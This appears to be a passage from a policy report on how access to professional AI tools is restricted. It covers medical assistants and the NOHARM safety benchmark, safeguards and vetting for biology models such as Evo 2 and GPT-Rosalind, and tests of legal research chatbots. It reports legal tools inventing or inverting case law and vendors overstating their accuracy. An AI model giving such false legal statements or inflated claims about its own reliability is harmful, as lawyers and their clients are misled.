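OpenEvidence also asks for an NPI. The CU Anschutz Library, a medical library in Colorado, tells professionals to enter their number and students to enter their school and graduation date. An NPI is weak proof of identity because the government publishes the numbers in a searchable register. OpenEvidence (2025) says in its terms of use only that it "may attempt to verify" what people enter.

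The check limits or blocks access for some medical librarians. The librarian who wrote Mount Sinai's *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool* had no NPI and could run only two searches a day in 2024. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes another, Michelle Kraft, who could not get in at all. Kraft complains that this prevents librarians, who evaluate medical sources for a living, from assessing the ones OpenEvidence uses.

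| | ChatGPT for Healthcare | ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Staff of healthcare organisations | Individual US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists | Individual health professionals and students |
| Who checks them | The employer | An outside company, from the NPI and licence | OpenEvidence, from the NPI or school details |
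| Price | Contract based on size and needs, with a shared pool of credits | Free | Free, with advertising |

Drug and medical-device companies pay for the advertising on OpenEvidence, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). In December 2026, OpenEvidence offered every US health system a version that works with any electronic record system and, according to Pennic's *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (2026), has no licence or integration fees. The advertisers have an interest in what doctors prescribe. That doesn't mean they influence the answers, but a hospital should ask how OpenEvidence keeps advertising separate from the answers before connecting the chatbot to its records.

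OpenEvidence also describes its purpose inconsistently. In its app store listing, it calls the product "Clinical Decision Support", but in its terms it offers the service for "educational and informational purposes only" and says the service is not meant to diagnose or to recommend a particular therapy. Some of the terms seem to be written for patients rather than doctors, such as the advice to call 911 in a medical emergency instead of using the content. The terms also limit use of the content to the United States, although the company counts 1.2 million users abroad, most of whom presumably have no NPI.

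### What OpenAI requires of hospitals

OpenAI forbids users to rely "primarily or solely" on ChatGPT for Healthcare, and its service terms require them to verify the output. OpenAI also forbids them to use it to analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical equipment, such as ECG waveforms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and genomic sequences.

OpenAI probably took these limits from US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse such images or signals, and a health professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

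Customers that send patient data to OpenAI also sign a healthcare addendum. A version from November 2024, which predates ChatGPT for Healthcare, requires customers to test the service for accuracy in their own use cases. A careful hospital would repeat these tests whenever OpenAI replaced the model. Only people with the training and licences that a task requires may use the service for that task, and customers must not present the output as human work. OpenAI adds that it does not intend anyone to use the service "in a manner that constitutes a medical device".

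The addendum leaves most of the financial risk with the customer. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for any diagnosis or treatment a patient receives. It caps its total liability under the addendum at $1 million or three times what the customer paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Under the service terms, OpenAI covers some legal claims against customers, but only those about intellectual property.

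### Whether the new agents fit these terms

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agents for ChatGPT for Healthcare that operate clinical software by clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI scan that needs an insurer's approval. The information the insurer needs is often already in the patient's record, but staff have to find it and enter it on the insurer's website. An agent can do this instead, and the hospital can set which of the agent's steps need approval and keep a log.

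Pennic's *HLTH26* (2026) describes an agent that reads the notes on a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight, then drafts ibuprofen dosing instructions for the caregiver. The agent leaves the message unsent and the chart note unsigned until a clinician approves them.

This fits the rule on verification if the clinician checks the dose. It also fits the rule on images, because the agent reads notes about the fracture, not the X-ray. But the agents work by looking at the screen, so they may also see a scan or an ECG trace beside the text in a patient's record. To comply, a hospital would need to control which screens an agent can open and what it does with them.

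OpenAI's connection to Epic's record software is read-only, so ChatGPT can't use it to change a patient's chart. This gives less protection than it seems to, because an agent that operates the same software through its screens can type into the records.

The dosing instructions are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's general statement that it doesn't intend its services for diagnosis or treatment. Giving a painkiller to a child with a broken bone is treatment in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also suggests using ChatGPT for Healthcare to "reason through differentials" (lists of possible diagnoses). The statement has no exception for clinicians, though OpenAI could reply that the clinician makes the final decision.

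A nurse who approves the draft and sends it under her own name could also break the addendum's rule against passing off output as human work, because the caregiver will probably assume that she wrote it. A hospital could avoid this by labelling such messages as AI-drafted.

OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on simulated tasks from clinicians' inboxes. Reviewers rated 99% of its actions safe across 325 tasks, and physicians called it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments. If one task in 100 produced an unsafe draft in practice, a clinic that gave the agent 100 tasks a day would have to catch about one unsafe draft a day. Staff who have just approved dozens of good drafts may not read the next one closely. OpenAI's terms make the customer responsible for supervising agents and for what they do.

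### How well doctors can check the answers

The best reason to reserve a medical assistant for professionals is that a doctor can compare its answer with the examination findings and will often recognise a dangerous dose, while a patient usually can't do either. For the same reason, the US exemption depends on whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. ChatGPT for Healthcare and OpenEvidence both give citations, which make such a review possible.

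Doctors often ask these assistants about subjects they know less well. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article, summarises a study in the medical journal JAMA of 271 million questions that more than 950,000 US clinicians put to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the doctor's own field. Many doctors therefore need the most help with subjects where they would struggle to spot an error in the answer.

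Treatment accounted for 33.1% of the questions and diagnosis for 13.9%, whereas most published tests of medical AI concentrate on diagnosis and exam questions. In an accompanying editorial, JAMA's editors warn that a citation doesn't guarantee that the software interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. Early-career doctors are among the heaviest users, and the editors also ask whether ready-made summaries help them learn or spare them the effort through which they learn to reason.

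The JAMA study didn't measure whether the answers were correct or what happened to patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company.

### The NOHARM benchmark

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) test the kind of treatment and follow-up advice that these doctors often want. They took questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024, changed details to protect patients, and selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. They also made ten variants of each case by adding or altering details that should not affect the advice.

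Eight AI models suggested possible actions for each case, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Physicians merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each action, drawn from a panel of 29 who were all board-certified, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists. The rating scale combined a standard method for judging whether an action's benefits outweigh its harms with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. Wu and colleagues treated a potential harm as severe only if all three raters did.

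An AI grader then compared each system's answer with these ratings. Recommending a harmful action is an error of commission, and leaving out a necessary one is an error of omission. In the latest version, with results from spring 2026, Wu and colleagues focus on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

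Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A doctor may find these harder to notice than a wrong dose, because a missing test does not appear on the screen. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a chatbot's advice.

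NOHARM's percentages show how often severe harm could follow if a doctor treated a system's answer as a complete plan. They don't measure how many patients suffer harm when doctors use these systems alongside their own judgement. The cases come from outpatient care, so the results may not apply to hospital wards.

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no statistically significant difference between them. This supports the view that a product designed for doctors can be safer than a general-purpose model. But the UBC Wiki page quotes a study in which leading general-purpose models beat clinical AI tools in all three of its evaluations. The two teams used different tests, so a hospital can't assume that a clinical tool will give better answers just because it is designed for doctors.

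Wu and colleagues also tested several clinical products by hand on about a tenth of the benchmark. Wherever they could compare, the product scored worse than the same system had in automated tests. The tests were run on different dates, which may explain some of the gap, but hospitals should test the product their staff will use.

OpenEvidence has since released newer models. Its Darwin model answered every question correctly on the MedQA exam in September 2026, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). However, a model that picks the right option from a list may still omit a needed follow-up test when the test isn't listed.

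### Doctors with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 US generalist physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than without it.

The score combines precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes:

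*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose a patient needs six actions. A doctor recommends four, of which three are appropriate. Her precision is 0.75 and her recall is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.60. If she adds two more appropriate actions that the AI suggested, both figures rise to 0.83, and so does her score. The real score also gives more weight to severe errors.

Many of the physicians missed this kind of gain. Some didn't use the AI available to them. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Physicians with AI still scored lower than leading models working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's.

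Taken literally, that result means these doctors would have done better, on average, by accepting every suggestion than by choosing among them. That is a problem for a product whose safety depends on the doctor's judgement. But the scoring rewards completeness, and a busy doctor may leave routine advice out of a written plan and still give it to the patient. An average can also hide a single suggestion that a doctor was right to reject.

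The study provides more evidence about doctors ignoring good advice than about them following bad advice. Wu and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong, and expect more accurate systems to make it worse because doctors will trust them more. Researchers could measure this bias directly by planting errors in some answers and counting how many doctors act on them.

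OpenEvidence (2026) advertised that physicians in what appears to be the same study had chosen its chatbot more often than all other AI chatbots combined. But only some of the tools that physicians chose for themselves were associated with better scores, so popularity is a poor guide to quality here.

### Use at work, with or without the hospital's approval

Clinicians have adopted these tools quickly. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians said they use AI professionally, a figure that covers everything from writing notes to choosing treatments. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* reproduces an NBC News report in which OpenEvidence says that about 650,000 US doctors use its chatbot, and that they used it in almost 27 million patient encounters in April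 2026. That is roughly two encounters per doctor each working day.

Many clinicians don't need their employer's permission to start using these assistants. OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians both offer personal accounts, and OpenAI lets clinicians open one even if their hospital already pays for ChatGPT for Healthcare. The hospital's administrators have no control over that personal account.

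Some clinicians probably also use ordinary ChatGPT at work. When OpenAI launched its version for clinicians in April 2026, it said that clinicians' use of ChatGPT had already more than doubled in a year. Some of these clinicians may have had access through an employer, but the others must have used accounts that OpenAI had not set up for clinical work. OpenAI didn't say how many clinicians used such accounts or whether their hospitals knew.

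The most immediate risk of such use is to patient privacy. US law requires a company to sign a business associate agreement before it handles patients' records for a hospital or doctor. OpenAI offers this agreement to individual clinicians, but tells them not to enter identifiable patient information unless they have the authority to sign it. A doctor in private practice may well have that authority, but one on a hospital's staff may not, and would then have to remove identifying details before asking a question.

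### What developers and supporters reply

OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, responds to safety concerns by saying "It's not an oracle, it's a tool", in an article quoted on an ethics blog (Currier, 2026). OpenAI likewise says that clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions. Both replies are consistent with the companies' terms, but they rely on doctors checking the answers.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT for Clinicians gives good answers. Optometry Times (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4, as set up in that product, outscored answers written by physicians on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI designed that test, but Wu and colleagues, who are independent of the company, also found that leading models scored higher than generalist physicians.

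Wu and colleagues make a more persuasive argument for these tools by comparing them with doing nothing. In the cases they studied, doing nothing carried a higher risk of severe harm than following the advice of any of the models. Many patients wait a long time to see a specialist, and a primary care doctor who gets useful advice the same day may be able to start the right tests in the meantime. The comparison favors AI, though, because few doctors would do nothing while a patient waits.

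Other supporters stress the time that AI saves on paperwork. A doctor named Dashevsky told KION, a Californian broadcaster, that using a chatbot to write letters to insurers had been a "game-changer". In Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*, Robert Purinton of the hospital group AdventHealth says that the goal is to give staff more time for "human connection". Such savings are plausible for letters, because the doctor already knows the patient and can check a draft quickly. Advice on an unfamiliar treatment saves less time if the doctor reads the cited studies, as the terms effectively require.

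## Biology models: withheld training data and vetted access

Companies reserve medical assistants for clinicians partly because clinicians can catch mistakes. Developers who restrict biology models are more concerned that a malicious person could use accurate output to cause harm. Some leave certain genetic data out of training so that the model they release to everyone contains little information about dangerous viruses. Others keep the model on their own servers and vet people who ask to use it.

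### What the models do

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides and written as A, C, G and T. Parts of it are instructions for making proteins, the folded chains of amino acids that carry out most of a cell's functions. A generative model of DNA learns to predict the next letter in known genomes, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next piece of text. Protein models learn from amino acid sequences in a similar way.

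Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and its partners, including the chip company NVIDIA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. They trained the larger one on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from organisms as different as bacteria, plants and humans. It can take in a million letters at once, enough for the whole genome of a simple bacterium.

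Researchers can use such a model to judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities it gives to the original and altered sequences. A sharp drop suggests that the mutation is harmful, because similar changes have seldom survived evolution. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 this way on many kinds of genes, and also built a classifier on top of it for variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

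Researchers can also use the model to write new DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how they do this with an earlier version of Evo. Bacterial genes with related functions tend to sit near each other, so the researchers prompt the model with the DNA around a known gene to generate a new one with a similar function.

A laboratory has to make and test a proposed DNA sequence to find out whether it works. In April 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* noted that nobody had yet made any of Evo 2's generated genomes and tested them in living cells. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) cites later work on using genome language models to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

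### Why developers worry about misuse

A biologist who receives a bad design from Evo 2 will usually find out in the laboratory, after losing some time and money, while a patient who receives bad advice from a chatbot may have no way to test it. However, a clinic that used Evo 2 to tell a woman whether her BRCA1 variant was harmless would need to validate it as carefully as any medical model.

The greater concern is deliberate harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the risk as malicious people with legitimate access to AI systems using them to create biological threats, such as a bioweapon. A disclaimer does not stop such a person. Improving accuracy, the usual remedy for bad medical advice, doesn't help either, because a more accurate model may also be more useful for causing harm.

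GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that accidents get too little attention because of this focus on misuse. The research organisation expects AI to let more people attempt advanced biological work, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. It describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less severe than misuse, which is rarer. A developer that checks only applicants' intentions would miss the risk of accidents.

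### How Evo 2's developers limited what it can do

A model learns to predict the kinds of sequence it is trained on, so Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They released the model's weights, code and training data under an open-source licence.

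This safeguard is built into the weights, so everyone who downloads Evo 2 gets it. The developers also tested whether it worked as intended.

In one test, they measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a sequence:

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each letter that actually came next. A model that gave the four DNA letters equal probabilities would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave the correct letter a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 had high perplexity on the genomes of eukaryotic viruses, which means it predicts them poorly.

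The other test compared Evo 2's probabilities with laboratory measurements of how well many slightly altered versions of a protein worked. For bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2's probabilities matched the measurements about as well as those of leading protein models did. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, the developers found no correlation.

The contrast between these results suggests that the exclusion worked, because a model that was bad at judging proteins in general would also have failed on the bacterial and human ones. Viral proteins may be harder to predict for other reasons, though. The cleanest comparison would be with a second Evo 2 trained with the missing genomes included, but that would create the model the developers wanted to avoid. Both tests also measure prediction rather than design, but Evo 2 generates DNA from the same probabilities it uses to score sequences,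 so a model that predicts these viruses poorly should also be poor at designing them.

As with MeditronFO, the training data are public, so outsiders can check that the excluded genomes really are missing.

Researchers have since questioned how long withholding training data remains effective once a model's weights are public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, warns in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* against treating a safeguard as proof that nobody can use a model for harm.

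### ESM3 and AlphaFold 3

ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. According to Epoch AI, the training data for the open-weights version exclude certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. A developer that filters only its open version can keep a more capable one on its own servers for customers it trusts. The Arc Institute gave up that option when it released all of Evo 2.

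Google DeepMind's safeguard for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, is to give the weights only to researchers whose requests it approves. An approved researcher could still pass the files on, and the recipient would then have the same model as approved scientists. By contrast, anyone who receives a copy of the open ESM3 still gets the filtered model.

The advantage of a request form over filtering the training data is that it doesn't make the model less useful to people with a good reason to use it. Evo 2's training data was filtered, so the model gives vaccine researchers little help with viruses that infect people.

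### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a language model for biologists. They can ask it to review papers, plan experiments or analyse data with outside tools, including specialist biology models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), published on April 16, announced a preview for approved business customers in the United States. The first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. On September 11, OpenAI ended the preview and opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide.

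Access goes to organisations and academic laboratories, and each must then decide which of its staff may use the model. A private person can't get it by paying for a subscription. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the current terms:

| | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments | "Frontier biological work" |
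| Models | A version of Rosalind 5.5 with its own safeguards | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
| Monitoring | Stricter | Less strict |
| Review | Approval for Discovery only | Further review and approval for organisations moving up from Discovery |

OpenAI monitors the less powerful tier more closely, probably because it has vetted those customers less thoroughly.

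Universities can apply through their own agreements with OpenAI. Since October 15, 2026, when the company published *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, eligible laboratories have also been able to get sponsored access. This plan is open only to laboratories at US universities, and the head of the laboratory or another designated leader has to apply. A university email address isn't enough to qualify, and each approval covers only one laboratory.

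Governments have a separate route to access. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how OpenAI extended access to selected US agencies and allied partners that work on public health and biodefence. OpenAI also sponsors developers of defensive tools, including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building software that helps suppliers of synthetic DNA spot dangerous orders.

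### What OpenAI checks before granting access

OpenAI examines an applicant's whole organisation before giving access to GPT-Rosalind, whereas a US clinician can get its free medical assistant with a professional number and a licence. In the preview's application form, *Request access*, OpenAI looked for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. The person submitting the form also had to pass a government ID check and give basic business information.

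OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) says that the company verifies businesses and runs compliance checks to keep out fraudulent applicants, and considers whether the proposed use is credible. Under the current terms, an applicant must have authority to represent the organisation, and a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before anyone can start.

Approved customers may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work. Even those with API access can't build it into a product for outside users, so nobody can use it to offer a public chatbot like the medical GPTs that thousands of people released. A DNA supplier could use the model to develop a screening tool, but would apparently need an exception to let its customers query GPT-Rosalind through that tool.

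### What OpenAI monitors afterwards

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", but still trained it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. The company calls trusted access the primary safeguard. In June, it was not using automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produced them, though it does this with its widely available models. OpenAI wrote this before it created the two tiers, and Discovery now has its own safeguards.

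In the June set-up, some safeguards applied after the model had answered. Automated classifiers or unusual account activity could lead OpenAI to investigate, sometimes with help from specialists. OpenAI also looked for work that didn't match the approved purpose. It could then ask the customer for an explanation, or restrict or revoke access.

This arrangement makes sense if the vetting is good. A filter that blocks words related to dangerous viruses would also block much of a vaccine laboratory's work, whereas reviewers know what work the laboratory said it would do. But a review that happens later can't stop a malicious employee from reading an answer. OpenAI relies on the customer to keep such people out, and requires it to limit access to those who need it and remove users who no longer do. OpenAI also acknowledges that its review of activity depends on the customer's set-up and on what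 information OpenAI can see. A drug company that negotiates strong privacy for its research may therefore leave OpenAI with less to monitor.

Scientists who pass the vetting mainly gain a model that refuses less often, though it is also moderately more skilled. On OpenAI's own test of laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI placed both models in its "High" category for biological and chemical capability, below "Critical". It says it did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, and that the model did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with a larger computing budget, on the tests most closely related to biological threats. Vetting GPT-Rosalind's users therefore can't contain the risk on its own. *Trusted access for life sciences* describes a separate OpenAI programme for organisations that want to use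 its mainline models for biology.

### How many biology models have safeguards

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) covers more than 360 models in Epoch AI's database. Villalobos and Atanasov prioritised recent models notable for their capability, scale or scientific impact. Fewer than 3% had any safeguards, which included filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

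Epoch AI's later survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its researchers searched three academic databases, found about 34,000 candidate papers, and used language models to discard irrelevant ones and extract details from the rest. They manually reviewed 72 notable models and every entry that reported a safeguard. Only 3.2% of the models had a safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release.

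The total includes large general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2, which make up more than half of the models with safeguards. Epoch AI reports safeguards for 95% of the general-purpose models and 1.4% of the others. It withholds the details of individual safeguards from the public database, but its percentages are consistent with 38 models having safeguards: 21 general-purpose and 17 specific to biology. About six of those 17 were trained on filtered data, as Evo 2 was.

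The two surveys selected models differently, so they don't rule out a change in between. The later figure may also be slightly too low. Epoch AI's researchers checked every reported safeguard and removed false reports, but they would not have found safeguards that the software missed in other papers. Developers may also have safeguards they never wrote about.

The 97% of biology models without safeguards are not necessarily dangerous. Epoch AI's survey covers everything from drug design tools to models that predict how a virus will behave, and these don't all need the same protection. Only 23% of the models have open weights. A more useful survey would first identify the models with serious potential for misuse and then examine how well their safeguards work, which Epoch AI did not try to assess.

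### The scientists' case for open release

Brixi and colleagues say they released Evo 2 to promote open science and help other researchers build on it. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Anthony Costa of NVIDIA argues that broad release gives "scientists around the world a new partner" against disease.

Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models, about one in five, were fine-tuned versions of an existing model. Of these, 58 were based on ESM-2, an older protein model related to ESM3. Without its weights, the teams that built them would have needed another base model or the money to train one.

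Open weights also give laboratories the privacy and stability that hospitals get from MedGemma, so a team can repeat an experiment years later with the same model. Vetting favours established institutions. A small laboratory in a poorer country may do excellent work but lack the security controls and compliance staff that OpenAI looks for, and it can't use the academic plan.

### The biosecurity case for restriction

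Supporters of restriction can answer that most science doesn't need the riskiest capabilities. Even without the excluded viruses in its training data, Evo 2 remains useful for studying cancer genes and bacteria. A developer can also relax an unnecessary restriction later, but can't recall weights after a harmful release.

Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on training AI with sensitive biological data. Such limits would go further than Evo 2's exclusion, which was voluntary and doesn't bind other developers. Controls on data may also be more effective than controls on computing power. Epoch AI judges that progress in biological AI depends more on data availability and quality than on computing power, perhaps even more so for abilities related to misuse.

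Scientists who work on defences against dangerous viruses stand to lose the most when developers withhold training data, which is the best argument for vetted access. With vetted access, a public health agency can get help that a developer wouldn't offer to everyone. Vetting can also address the risk of accidents if the developer asks about laboratory safety as well as motives. Leaving out data is still worthwhile for a model that anyone can download, since it makes the model less useful for harm and barely affects most users.

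### Who uses these models

There is little public evidence about who downloads open biology models. Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, and papers that build on a model reveal some of its users. But companies often don't publish their work, and people with bad intentions wouldn't publish theirs.

*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* uses Evo 2 for defence, screening metagenomic data (DNA from all the organisms in a sample) for features that matter to biosecurity. Although Evo 2 is an open model, the paper's own code and data are private because of the risk of misuse, and are shared only with suitable people after a review.

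OpenAI knows far more about GPT-Rosalind's users, because it has approved each organisation. It has named some, including the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. Its terms and the June system card don't give the number of applicants it has rejected or how often it has revoked access. Publishing those numbers would reveal little about any customer's research and help outsiders judge whether the vetting is strict.

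## Legal research tools and chatbots that give legal or financial advice

Lawyers can check a chatbot's work more easily than most people can. An invented court decision isn't in any law library, and the opposing side and the judge both have reason to look it up. Companies that sell AI research tools to lawyers nevertheless claimed in 2023 advertising that the tools had largely solved the problem of invented sources. Developers of general-purpose chatbots have been more cautious, and their terms of service make users responsible for legal and financial decisions.

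### How legal tools look up cases before answering

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell access to large databases of court decisions and statutes, and added chatbots to these databases in late 2023. Thomson Reuters added a second chatbot, Ask Practical Law AI, in January 2024, which searches only practical guides written by the company's own lawyers.

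All three use retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches the database for documents that resemble the question, often by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives the text it finds to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam. A model asked for the year of an obscure case may make a plausible guess from memory, but it can copy the date if it is given the text of the case.

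A legal research tool can make mistakes both when it searches for documents and when its model answers from them. The search may return a decision that closely matches the wording of a question but comes from the wrong state or has since been overruled by a higher court. Even with the right document, the model may mistake one side's argument for the court's ruling.

Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. The search probably retrieved this case because it involved a man named William Luther and used the word "judge" several times.

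### What the companies promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

The word "linked" limits LexisNexis's claim to a promise that each link would lead to a real document, not that the document would support the answer. That promise held even when the company's tool credited a real case to a fictional judge. A busy lawyer would probably take "hallucination-free" to mean more than that.

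### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers entered the questions in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

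An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. For example, an answer would count if it correctly said that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited a case about police questioning. Answers were incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no citations for its main points.

The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers. All figures are percentages.

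| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

OpenAI's GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of these tools. But it also answered more questions, and the answers that the two Thomson Reuters tools did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to guess instead of expressing uncertainty.

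Westlaw's hallucination rate was 33%, compared with 17% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219, and longer answers have more chances to include a mistake. But length probably explains only part of the difference. If Lexis+ AI kept its error rate per word but wrote answers as long as Westlaw's, its hallucination rate would rise to about 26%, still below Westlaw's.

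A quick check that the cited case exists would miss many of the errors. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the court had decided in several real cases. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Sometimes it repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was hiding citations that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, lawyers would lose their best clue that the statement was wrong.

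### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a spokesperson complained that researching cases and statutes "is not its intended use" and recommended the Westlaw tool instead. This was a fair explanation for the many incomplete answers, although Thomson Reuters had marketed the guides underlying Ask Practical Law AI as a source of accurate answers in all major practice areas. The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI (LawSites, 2024).

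Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Thomson Reuters says two lawyers graded the answers to hundreds of real research questions in those tests. Both figures could be right if customers ask easier questions than the researchers did. The tools were most accurate on the Stanford test's trick questions, which contained a false assumption, so those questions don't explain the gap. A law firm would need to see the company's questions and grading rules to know what the 90% means.

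LexisNexis used the first version of the study as advertising, announcing that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. The same study found that about one in six of Lexis+ AI's answers contained false or misleading information.

### A newer test without the market leaders

These results are out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and the language models behind such products have improved a great deal since 2024.

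Vals AI's *VLAIR* compares ChatGPT with three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, using answers from July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Practising lawyers answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers lost some marks because their shorter answers left out points in the reference answers, but they did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. ChatGPT matched the legal products' average accuracy of 80%, but the legal products scored six points higher on average for citing suitable sources. ChatGPT searches the web by default, so it can also look things up before it answers. On this evidence,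 a firm that buys a specialised tool is mainly paying for better citations, which matter a great deal in court.

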